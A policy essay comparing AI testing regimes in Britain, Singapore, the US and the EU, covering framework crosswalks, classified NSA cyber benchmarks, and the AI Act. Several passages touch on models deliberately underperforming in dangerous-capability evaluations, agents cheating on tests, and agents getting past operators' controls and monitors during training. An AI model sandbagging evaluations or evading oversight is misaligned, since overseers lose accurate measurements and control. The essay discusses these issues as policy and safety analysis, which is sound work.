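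Its record since then supports this choice. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that it has almost six times the funding of its US counterpart and more than three times the staff, and that system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic list several weaknesses that it found. It works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director came from the UK's signals intelligence agency. Money and staff explain much of this success, however, and a well-funded institute might have managed a small bias team as well. Nor has a narrower remit given it more power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it cannot compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. (The US also renamed its institute in 2025.)

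The strongest argument against separation is that each group loses methods it needs. Frontier evaluators increasingly have to measure what different people can do with a model, and ethics researchers have more experience studying people. The career experiment's method of changing one fact about a user and comparing the answers could also show whether a model gives more weapons help to someone who claims to be a scientist. Roytburg and Miller suggest that safety researchers' methods for examining a model's internal workings could help auditors find the sources of bias. They also propose joint benchmarks that require a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly.

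Separation also leaves some users unprotected, because safeguards can themselves cause harm. Silva found several papers, all of which appeared as ethics research, showing that toxic-language filters and some safety training work badly for speakers of African American English. If evaluators get past a developer's biology filter, the developer may make it stricter. The evaluators can then check whether their attack still works, but nobody will know whose harmless questions the filter now refuses unless someone also tests it with such questions in different dialects. This test needs no security clearance, but running it before release requires the early access that the institute already has.

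## Mapping one framework onto another: the NIST and AI Verify crosswalk

A bank with customers in Singapore and the United States may want to follow both AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Both are voluntary, and they cover much of the same material in different words and a different order. Two crosswalks match them so that companies do not have to do the same work twice. NIST (2023) produced the first, which covers its framework as a whole, in October 2023. Singapore's IMDA supplied the second, which covers NIST's guidance on generative AI, and NIST (2025) posted it in May 2025. That guidance includes the risk that AI will help someone obtain CBRN weapons, so readers can use the second crosswalk to check how much of the guidance on a catastrophic risk carries over from one trustworthy AI framework to another.

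### Four functions and 19 rows

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions: governing (setting policies and assigning responsibilities), mapping (identifying a system's context and risks), measuring (assessing those risks), and managing (deciding what to do about them). For a bank's loan chatbot, governing might include naming a manager responsible for it. The bank might learn through mapping that many customers write poor English, measure whether those customers get worse answers, and then manage the problem by repairing or withdrawing the chatbot.

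The functions have 19 numbered categories, which divide into subcategories. For the first crosswalk, NIST listed the numbers of related AI Verify checks beside each category. Govern 6, for example, covers risks from third-party software and data, and its matches include a check in which a company tests a vendor's claims about accuracy. A bank that has done this check for AI Verify can file the same record under Govern 6.

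Other rows are too broad to be much help. Measure 2, the category for evaluating whether systems are trustworthy, has matches under all 11 AI Verify principles, so a compliance officer learns little from that row except that AI Verify also covers trustworthiness.

The crosswalk table lists the checks only by number, so readers have to look up the text elsewhere. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Annex* (2024) puts the numbers and text side by side. For three checks, on what AI Verify then called organisational considerations, the text is only "[In development]", so NIST had matched its categories with checks that had no published wording.

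### 212 actions and 58 checks

The second crosswalk is much more detailed. It starts from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion to the main framework known as the Generative AI Profile. A profile applies the four functions to a particular technology or sector. This one covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- CBRN information or capabilities
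- confabulation, meaning false statements made with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and excessively uniform output
- poor interaction between people and AI, such as relying on it too much
- information integrity, which includes disinformation
- information security, which includes help with hacking
- intellectual property
- obscene or abusive content
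- problems with third-party components

NIST lists the 12 risks alphabetically, so CBRN's place at the top does not reflect its priority. NIST suggests 212 actions to address these risks, each with a code. For example, GV-1.3-002 is the second action under subcategory 1.3 of the govern function.

IMDA found at least one AI Verify check for each of the 212 actions, but the actions share only 58 checks. One check, Safety 4.3.1, is the match for 12 actions, so a company that used the table as a conversion chart could mark all 12 as done by answering yes to that check.

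The table also maps in only one direction, from NIST to AI Verify. It includes none of AI Verify's reproducibility checks, so a company could work through every row and still miss reproducibility, one of Singapore's 11 principles. IMDA did not explain its matches or rate how close they are, so the table does not distinguish a near-identical pair from a loose one.

### How NIST described the weapons risk in 2024

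NIST put the CBRN label on 31 of the 212 actions. More than 70 have the information integrity label, partly because the brief of the working group that advised NIST covered only governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure, and tracing the origin of digital content.

The profile also links each risk to characteristics of trustworthy AI. For CBRN, NIST chose "safe" and "explainable and interpretable". The second is a poor fit because making a model explainable doesn't make it less useful to someone making a weapon.

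NIST limited the profile to risks for which there was evidence in July 2024 and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. None of the 12 risks covers an AI system that escapes human control or copies itself. NIST did include weapons, but mainly as a danger "in the future". The studies it cited found that language models gave minimal help in planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered.

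That assessment is out of date. Anthropic now treats its models, partly as a precaution, as able to significantly help people with a basic technical background. NIST's other main point, that producing a chemical or biological agent would still take expertise, materials and infrastructure, has held up better. It is consistent with the null result of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices. NIST also advised monitoring whether AI systems can connect to specialised biological design tools, and this advice matters more now than it did then.

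A company reading the profile in late 2026 therefore has reason to be wary of the background section, but it can still use most of the actions, which do not depend on it. The profile's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" also needs care, because it quotes only the part of President Biden's 2023 executive order about a model's size, training and range of uses. The order also defined such models by their potential to help non-experts make CBRN weapons, as NIST noted in separate draft guidance.

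### Following the CBRN actions into AI Verify

The crosswalk consists of codes, so it never mentions CBRN. To find out what a company would have to do about weapons, a reader has to look up each labelled action in the profile, find its match in the crosswalk and read the check in AI Verify. The table below does this for five of the 31 actions.

| What NIST suggests | Matching AI Verify checks | What the company needs as evidence |
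|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002: set minimum thresholds and review them before approving deployment | Safety 4.3.1, Security 5.12.1 | A written risk assessment, and records showing that it manages the risks of model updates |
| GV-1.3-007: plan how to halt development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable | Safety 4.3.1 | The same risk assessment, including a plan to halt |
| GV-1.3-003: before developing a highly capable model, plan regular tests for CBRN and cyberattack risks | Safety 4.4.1 | A written process for monitoring risks, including an assessment of misuse before deployment |
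| GV-1.2-002: adopt policies for evaluating risky capabilities and safeguards, internally and externally | Robustness 6.7.1, Accountability 9.1.1 | For the robustness check, records of monitoring, such as accuracy, response times and error rates |
| MS-2.6-006: verify that the system properly handles requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks | Security 5.10.1, Security 5.11.1 | Records of monitoring inputs and outputs, such as log files |

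The two frameworks match most closely on the plan to halt, which has almost the same wording in both. Neither NIST nor IMDA specifies how a company would discover that a risk had become unacceptable.

The threshold in GV-1.3-002 mostly disappears in the crosswalk. For Safety 4.3.1, a company states which outcomes it would find unacceptable and has the documentation reviewed before deployment, but it does not have to set a level of capability or performance. Under Security 5.12.1, a company should treat a major update as a new version, but it can satisfy the check without measuring whether the new version is more dangerous.

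Safety 4.3.1 does include some testing. A company is supposed to carry out red-teaming and role-playing exercises to find possible failures, and to have a process for getting feedback from independent evaluations. A frontier developer could answer yes by submitting a full weapons evaluation, but so could a bank that spent an afternoon testing whether its chatbot would insult customers.

GV-1.3-003 comes closest to a dangerous capability evaluation, since NIST wants the test plan ready before a developer starts building a highly capable model. Under AI Verify's Safety 4.4.1, the process is to assign someone to review the model after deployment. The evidence for that process does include an assessment of misuse before deployment, but a short memo would be enough. IMDA did improve the wording, because its check is about whether people will misuse the model, while NIST's action is about whether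 the *model* may misuse CBRN information.

The word "capabilities" appears in both NIST's GV-1.2-002 and IMDA's Robustness 6.7.1, but its meaning changes. NIST labelled its action for CBRN and information security, while the evidence for 6.7.1 is about whether the AI keeps working as it should. Those records would show a fall in accuracy or a slow response, but probably not a new ability to design pathogens.

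The match for GV-1.3-004, which also has the CBRN label, is even weaker. NIST suggests asking communities which uses of the AI would be unacceptable. IMDA matched this with two accountability checks and with Fairness 7.7.1, in which a company consults affected communities about the right definition of fairness. That fairness check is only for traditional AI in AI Verify, but the crosswalk is for generative AI.

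None of these steps requires a capability test. All of NIST's actions are suggestions, and NIST notes that not every action is relevant to every organisation. Seven of the 31 CBRN actions lead to Singapore's safety checks that mention CBRN, but a company answers those checks with documents. Only two of the 31 lead to a check that IMDA classifies as technical testing, Safety 4.1.1. That check involves benchmarks and red-teaming, and its examples of harm are hallucination and general toxicity. The company chooses the benchmarks and decides whether the scores are acceptable, so it could pass with a toxicity test alone.

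This is reasonable for the bank, but it would be a problem if a frontier developer used the same table to show that it had dealt with NIST's CBRN actions.

### The same four functions with dangerous capabilities included

The missing test would fit the form of NIST's framework. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, keeps the framework's four functions and numbering but is written mainly for developers of the largest and most advanced models. Its high-priority steps, described as minimum expectations, include using red teams and adversarial testing to identify dangerous capabilities.

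Berkeley's profile puts dangerous capability testing under Measure 1.1, the subcategory in which an organisation chooses how to measure its risks, "starting with the most significant". NIST's Generative AI Profile lists nine actions under the same heading, several of which are about tracing digital content or getting feedback from different groups of people. The closest to a dangerous capability test is a suggestion to evaluate new methods of measuring risks, including CBRN and offensive cyber risks. A developer following NIST's profile might therefore only review methods of testing for dangerous capabilities, without testing its own model as Berkeley's profile would have it do.

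The two documents differ in a similar way on thresholds and release decisions. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to set limits on the risk they will tolerate (Map 1.5) and to check the high-priority steps whenever they decide whether to proceed with a major stage of development or deployment (Manage 1.1). The Generative AI Profile has no actions under either subcategory. Both subcategories remain in NIST's main framework, and GV-1.3-002 covers some of the same ground, but a reader of the crosswalk would not find them.

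The Berkeley profile also deals with problems specific to frontier testing, such as models that deliberately underperform during evaluations of hazardous capabilities. It keeps the concerns of trustworthy AI too, listing bias and discrimination that affect many systems at once alongside CBRN weapons and loss of control among the possible sources of severe or catastrophic harm. This is good evidence that, on paper, one framework can hold both kinds of testing.

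Much of the difference comes from the intended users. NIST wrote for organisations in every sector, most of which will never train a frontier model. Barrett and colleagues could ask for more because they were writing for a few well-resourced developers.

But the form has a weakness that better actions would not fix, because NIST's framework lets each organisation decide which of its risks are most significant and how much risk it will accept. A bank can reasonably put biased lending first, but nothing in the framework would stop a frontier developer from doing the same. The Berkeley profile narrows that freedom by naming dangerous capabilities as a priority, but developers still set their own limits, and a university cannot make anyone follow its advice.

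### The ISO mapping and the problem of old numbers

Singapore has also matched AI Verify with ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations manage AI. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) covers nine groups of controls, from policies on AI to relations with suppliers. Information for users, for instance, corresponds to AI Verify's transparency checks. A company could consider weapons misuse under the controls for assessing a system's effects on individuals and society, but none of the control titles mentions it. Wael William Diab, who chairs the ISO committee for AI standards, wrote on the AI Verify Foundation's website in praise of the mapping as a practical step towards global harmonisation.

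This mapping has become harder to use since IMDA revised AI Verify in May 2025. Three of the nine groups, on AI policies, resources and responsible use, have matches only under "organisational considerations", a heading the framework no longer has. IMDA may have moved some of the content elsewhere, but a company can't find it using the mapping's numbers.

The 2023 crosswalk with NIST has a less obvious version of the same problem. The Future of Privacy Forum's annex shows that Safety 4.3.1 in the old checklist was about assigning someone to review a model after deployment. In the new checklist, that check is Safety 4.4.1, and 4.3.1 is the risk assessment that includes a plan to halt. A bank that used the 2023 crosswalk with the new checklist would find a check numbered 4.3.1 and might not notice that it was the wrong one.

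### What a crosswalk saves and what it cannot establish

The crosswalk saves an ordinary company work. The bank can write one risk assessment for its chatbot, keep it under Safety 4.3.1 and use it as a starting point for up to 12 of NIST's actions. If its American customers use NIST's terms, its staff can find the relevant Singaporean record without reading both frameworks in full. The crosswalk also helps the bank find gaps in its own work, provided it reads the full text of each action, not just its code.

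NIST's website also has crosswalks to guidelines from Japan and South Korea, so the bank could map from AI Verify to NIST and then to the Korean guidebook. But each step adds its own loose matches. If "capabilities" already changes meaning in one crosswalk, a weapons test mapped through two could be matched to something with little relation to it.

According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, listing a crosswalk does not mean that NIST endorses the other framework or that either framework fully covers the other. NIST staff check that a submitted crosswalk reflects the AI Risk Management Framework accurately, maps it to a free resource and does not advertise a product, but they do not check any company's answers.

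Of the four degrees of joining, the crosswalks therefore provide shared vocabulary. They do not give the two countries a common test method, and an American customer does not have to accept an AI Verify report in place of its own review.

IMDA and NIST could easily improve some of this. They could add a column that grades each match as full, partial or missing, and leave a row blank where nothing fits. A second column could show whether the evidence is a document or a measurement made by running the AI. For the 31 CBRN actions, that column would show a measurement in only two rows, so a frontier developer's customers could see what they still needed to ask.

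## The United States: public methods and classified tests

The US government does both kinds of testing in one agency. NIST wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, which any company can use to check an ordinary product, and it also runs the government's institute for testing frontier models. NIST's staff therefore have a better chance than most to apply methods from one field to the other, whereas Britain splits these jobs between different parts of government. In June 2026, however, President Trump directed the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, to use classified tests to decide which models have dangerous cyber capabilities.

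### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency, created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes Lutnick's complaint that others had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation. Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

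The center changed less than his words suggested. NIST (2025) announced that it would stay within the agency and act as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the center as keeping the same core mission under a new name.

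CAISI kept testing models, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It appears to have published reports on only a few. NIST's list of announcements includes a handful of evaluations from this period, two of them on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving NIST access to their models under agreements since 2024, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Much of the frontier testing was therefore already hidden from the public before anyone in the White House asked for secrecy.

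The May announcement added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI had also updated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its evaluators can test models before and after release, and developers frequently give them versions with weaker safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can join, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

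The same small office also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI at the point of purchase. A civil servant choosing a chatbot has much the same questions as a bank, so for a time CAISI did some trustworthiness testing as well as some dangerous capability evaluations.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a process that works roughly as follows:

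1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets that definition.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
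5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before this limited release, although several news reports say they come before a public one. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The benchmark covers only cyberattack, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself make a model count as covered.

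The threshold also has less force than the ones in developers' own policies. Anthropic has committed itself to act when a model reaches its threshold for novel weapons, whereas a developer whose model reaches the NSA's threshold receives an invitation. By its own terms, the order cannot be read as a licensing, preclearance or permit requirement. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that a developer can apparently release a model over the government's objections.

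Developers have reason to be careful about doing so. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the department apparently acted on another company's tip about a loophole in the models' safeguards. The government then worked with Anthropic to improve security before the models returned to the market. All of this happened before the classified benchmark could have been ready, and the export powers are unrelated to the threshold.

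The order leaves other gaps. The Congressional Research Service warns that dangerous models could escape review if developers decline to take part, if the definition is too narrow or if 30 days is too short. It adds that a government store of sensitive model details would be a target for attackers. The order provides no new money, and the Brennan Center doubts that the agencies have the staff they need. CISA had lost a third of its staff under Trump, and the Treasury knows about threats to banks but has little AI expertise. NIST, which already had testing agreements with five large developers, has only a consulting role.

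National security policy still uses the language of trustworthy AI. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum on national security agencies' use of AI, calling for any system they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". An intelligence analyst needs a robust chatbot for much the same reason a bank clerk does. These criteria apply to the tools the agencies themselves use, whereas the order's benchmark concerns what an attacker could do with a model.

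### The pause in publishing and the private framework

On June 9, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. The story, summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and the instruction reportedly came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some people in the administration thought the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models and sharing the results within government. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause.

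If there was a pause, it was not complete, because CAISI has since published assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August. NIST's list also includes a joint exercise with Britain's institute. The two assessments that CAISI carried out alone are both of Chinese models with downloadable weights, which anyone can test without a confidentiality agreement. That may fully explain why CAISI published them. Still, a company choosing a model can read the US government's opinion of a Chinese product but usually not of the American competitor.

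The order's 60-day period ended on August 1. Three days later, the White House reviewed a draft of the voluntary framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The definition of a covered model, the criteria and the names of the trusted partners would stay private. According to a Politico report cited by Semafor, the vetting would cover only US developers' top products and exempt cheaper AI software.

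Singapore's AI Verify, like the American framework, is voluntary and lets companies keep bad results to themselves. However, Singapore publishes every check, so a customer who never sees a company's report still knows what the company should have checked. Under the American framework, only the government and the participating companies know what a test is supposed to cover.

### "Super intelligence" and a third name for the institute

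On September 29, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). By October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The NSA's AI Security Center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center.

The new term makes it harder to tell the two kinds of testing apart. Giella explains that frontier developers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. NIST's 2017 page on AI research, testing and standards is now titled *Super intelligence*. Taken literally, the new term also covers a model that scores loan applications. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal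 definition. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stand until a new one takes effect, but compliance staff have to deal with two sets of terms for the same systems.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now sets out a division of labour that puts the center in charge of *unclassified* evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Unclassified evaluations are not necessarily published. The center is also supposed to help industry develop voluntary standards, assess adversaries' systems for hidden weaknesses, guard against foreign governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and help ensure US dominance of international standards. Given the last two duties, a foreign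 regulator might reasonably wonder whether the center would publish unfavourable findings about an American model.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October, now sits above the agencies. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Because an intelligence chief is in charge of coordination, decisions about what to publish are likely to lean towards caution.

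On the day of the renaming order, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord has four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits, and that the White House is considering making the terms binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

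Auditors can assess internal controls and board oversight mostly through process checks, which they can complete from documents, much as a bank answers AI Verify's questions on accountability. The external audits could be more demanding if auditors run their own tests. An auditor who only confirms that a company followed its testing policy would learn little about whether the model is dangerous.

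### NIST's public guidance on methods

NIST published a good deal about testing methods even as the results became harder to see. The three most relevant drafts are from 2026, and all are voluntary.

| Draft | Subject | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks for language models and agents | January |
| NIST AI 200-2 | TEVV-Athlon, a way to design a custom assessment of any AI system | August |
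| NIST SP 2400-801 | Uplift | November |

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which CAISI wrote partly from its experience of testing frontier models with American developers, describes three groups of practices. The first covers defining what evaluators want to find out and choosing benchmarks that fit, the second covers setting up and running the tests, and the third covers analysing and reporting the results. NIST wants developers, outside evaluators and companies that deploy AI to use the guidance, and it expects clearer reports to benefit people who buy AI.

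A bank could use these steps to measure how often its chatbot misstates a fee, and a government evaluator could use them to measure how often a model breaks into a practice network. Both would have to decide how many attempts to allow and which tools to provide, and report those choices. The approach works better for cyberattacks, where a program can score the result, than for biology. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every goal, though they are useful to testers short of time, expertise or money.

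Statistics are just as easy to share. A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis. An invented case shows why that matters. Suppose a model solves 55 of 100 attack tasks, and the government's threshold is 60%. If the tasks are a random sample of the attacks that matter, the standard error is:

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 points

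The 95% interval runs from about 45% to 65%, so the evaluators cannot be confident that the model is below the threshold. Running the same 100 tasks ten times would give a more precise score for those tasks, but it would leave most of the uncertainty about other attacks. Evaluators can therefore use the narrower interval only if they care about just those 100 tasks. A bank that tests its chatbot on 100 loan questions also has to decide whether it cares about only those questions or about loan questions in general.

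The second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is broader. AI 800-2 is about language models, so it would not help the bank with its loan-scoring model, but the newer framework covers statistical models, language models, agents and other systems. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, which the AI Risk Management Framework calls for without providing a full method. An organisation starts from its own objectives and designs an assessment in four stages. The resulting assessment, the TEVV-Athlon, is a little like a decathlon. The system goes through a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to what the organisation wants to measure.

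For the bank's chatbot, the Blocks might concern fairness and accuracy. A frontier developer could use the same structure to measure how well a model finds software flaws. But the structure suits ordinary products better, for two reasons. It concentrates on the real-world impact of systems, while dangerous capability evaluators often want to know what a model can do without the safeguards users will encounter. Each organisation also sets its own objectives, so a developer could leave out weapons and cyberattack and still have a complete TEVV-Athlon. NIST's Generative AI Profile leaves developers the same freedom.

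NIST opened the November draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until February 22, 2027. A benchmark of the kind the NSA oversees measures a model's cyber capabilities, while an uplift study can show whether the model makes an attacker more successful than his existing tools do. Of the three subjects, uplift is perhaps the most natural one for public and classified testers to work on together, because neither can measure it without studying people.

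In October, CAISSI, the NSA's center and CISA also released guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It covers incidents during training or testing in which an AI agent gets past its operator's controls by taking significant actions nobody told it to take. Its ten practices address preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They include securing the monitors that watch an agent and checking containment before restarting it.

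The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. A bank that lets an agent move money, for example, could turn several of the practices into process checks. The last two practices are notifying the government and sharing information publicly, so the agencies are asking developers to be more open about incidents than the White House has been about its own framework.

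### What secrecy protects and what it costs

A cyber evaluation's tasks may contain working attacks, and a criminal could learn from its results which model to steal or which safeguard to get around. The government may also want to use what it learns in its own operations. The Semafor column argues that early access gives the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. It adds that outsiders may be imagining more secrecy than there is, and that "there isn't a ball to hide yet" because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

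Tests can also lose their value once people know them. A developer that trains on an ordinary benchmark's questions gets a score that is too high. A developer facing a danger threshold has the opposite incentive, and could train its model to fail the known tasks while leaving similar skills intact. The score would then be too low, which is the more dangerous error. A government that wants to prevent this has to hide the tasks, but it can still announce what they cover. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a public programme described in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), grades models on exclusive data. AILuminate combines hidden prompts with published definitions and grades.

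How good the case for secrecy is therefore depends on what the government is keeping secret.

| Information | Case for secrecy | Cost of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and solutions | Strong | Outsiders cannot find faulty tasks |
| Weaknesses found in a model | Strong until the developer fixes them | Users do not know to take precautions |
| Whether a named model crossed the threshold | Moderate, since attackers would learn which model to seek out | Buyers and foreign regulators cannot rely on the result |
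| Definition of a covered frontier model | Weak, unless it reveals the tasks | Nobody outside can tell which developers should have come forward |
| Names of participating developers | Weak | Developers that stay away face no public pressure |

Critics of the framework mostly accept the first two rows. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) agrees in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that evaluators should withhold details that would help someone launch a cyberattack, but objects to hiding the definitions and criteria as well. He argues that evaluations exist so that someone other than the developer can tell the public whether the developer's safety claims are sound. If people cannot see who tested a model or how, they may suspect that favouritism or a political grudge decided whether the government approved it.

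He concludes that a framework like this is worse than none. That goes too far. If a secret test reveals a way around a safeguard and the developer fixes it, users are safer whether or not they hear about it. But his argument about trust is sound, particularly after the government restricted one company's models and explained its reasons only vaguely.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". The framework is weak because it is both secret and voluntary. Inspectors with legal powers can enforce a secret rule, and customers can put pressure on companies that ignore a public voluntary one. A developer that quietly declines to take part in the American framework faces neither legal enforcement nor customer pressure, though it may still fear export controls.

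Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made a more modest request in a June letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He welcomed the NSA's expertise and asked that CAISI be allowed to publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The later assessments of Z.ai's models give him part of what he wanted, but they help researchers less, since evaluators also need to know how the strongest American models behave.

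Secrecy can also make the tests worse. Outsiders who can examine a test often spot problems such as AI agents cheating on it, which CAISI has written about publicly. With a classified benchmark, finding these problems depends on a small group of cleared staff, some of them in agencies that have recently lost experienced people.

### Which degrees of joining secrecy blocks

Secrecy does little harm to shared vocabulary. "Covered frontier model" has no public definition, but other countries can manage without the term. Replacing the term "AI" across the federal government is a bigger problem, because Singapore, the EU and the OECD still use it.

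The United States can share some of its test methods. Any government or company can adopt NIST's guidance on benchmarks and uplift, but the NSA can share its tasks only with people who have clearance. It might share them with close allies, and the US already tests models with Britain. Banks, universities and other governments can learn how American evaluators are supposed to work but cannot repeat the classified tests.

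Secrecy does the most damage when one institution needs to recognise another's test results. Suppose a Singaporean bank rents an American model, and the developer's model card mentions that the US government tested it. The bank can file the card under AI Verify's check on suppliers, but it cannot find out whether the model crossed the threshold, whether the testers had the version it is renting, or how hard they tried to bring out the model's capabilities. A foreign banking regulator would have the same problem. Intelligence agencies could accept each other's classified findings, but that would connect frontier testers only with one another.

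Two governments could make shared decisions without publishing anything, as long as each knew the other's evidence and threshold. The main obstacle on the American side is the order itself, which ties no decision to the threshold and leaves the developer to decide on release.

The government could repair some of the damage to recognised results, without revealing any tasks, by publishing a one-page statement for each released model. The statement would give the version, the dates, whether the safeguards were on, the hours spent on elicitation and the parts of NIST's guidance that the testers followed. It could omit the outcome where naming it would help attackers. A foreign regulator would still have to trust the NSA's judgement, but would know which model that judgement covered.

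## The European Union: both kinds of testing in one law

Unlike the voluntary American and Singaporean frameworks, the European Union's AI Act is a law, and it covers both kinds of testing. A company that sells software for choosing job candidates will have to test its accuracy and look for bias, while a company that develops a frontier model already has to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. When the hiring software runs on the frontier model, one product falls under both sets of rules.

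### Two sets of duties, two timetables

The Act classifies many AI systems by how people use them. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The provider of such a system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, must manage its risks, check its data for bias, keep technical records, give customers clear instructions and enable people to oversee it. The system must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

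Before selling the system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements. Providers of hiring software do this themselves, without an outside inspector. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to make the general requirements testable. Once the EU approves a standard, regulators will presume that a provider who follows it meets the matching requirement.

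The duties for general-purpose models depend on the model, not on any particular use. All developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. Developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

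| | High-risk systems, such as hiring software | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The system's provider, with some duties for the organisation that uses it | The model's developer |
| Who tests | The provider, plus an outside body for some products | The developer, plus outside evaluators under a code of practice |
| Who enforces | Mostly national authorities | The European Commission's AI Office |
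| When | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

The duties for hiring software were due to start in August 2026. A week before, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed them by 16 months, as the National Law Review reports. The Commission had proposed a delay largely because the standards were not ready. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the same law also gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. A company may need to know applicants' ethnicity, for example, to test whether its software puts some of them at a disadvantage.

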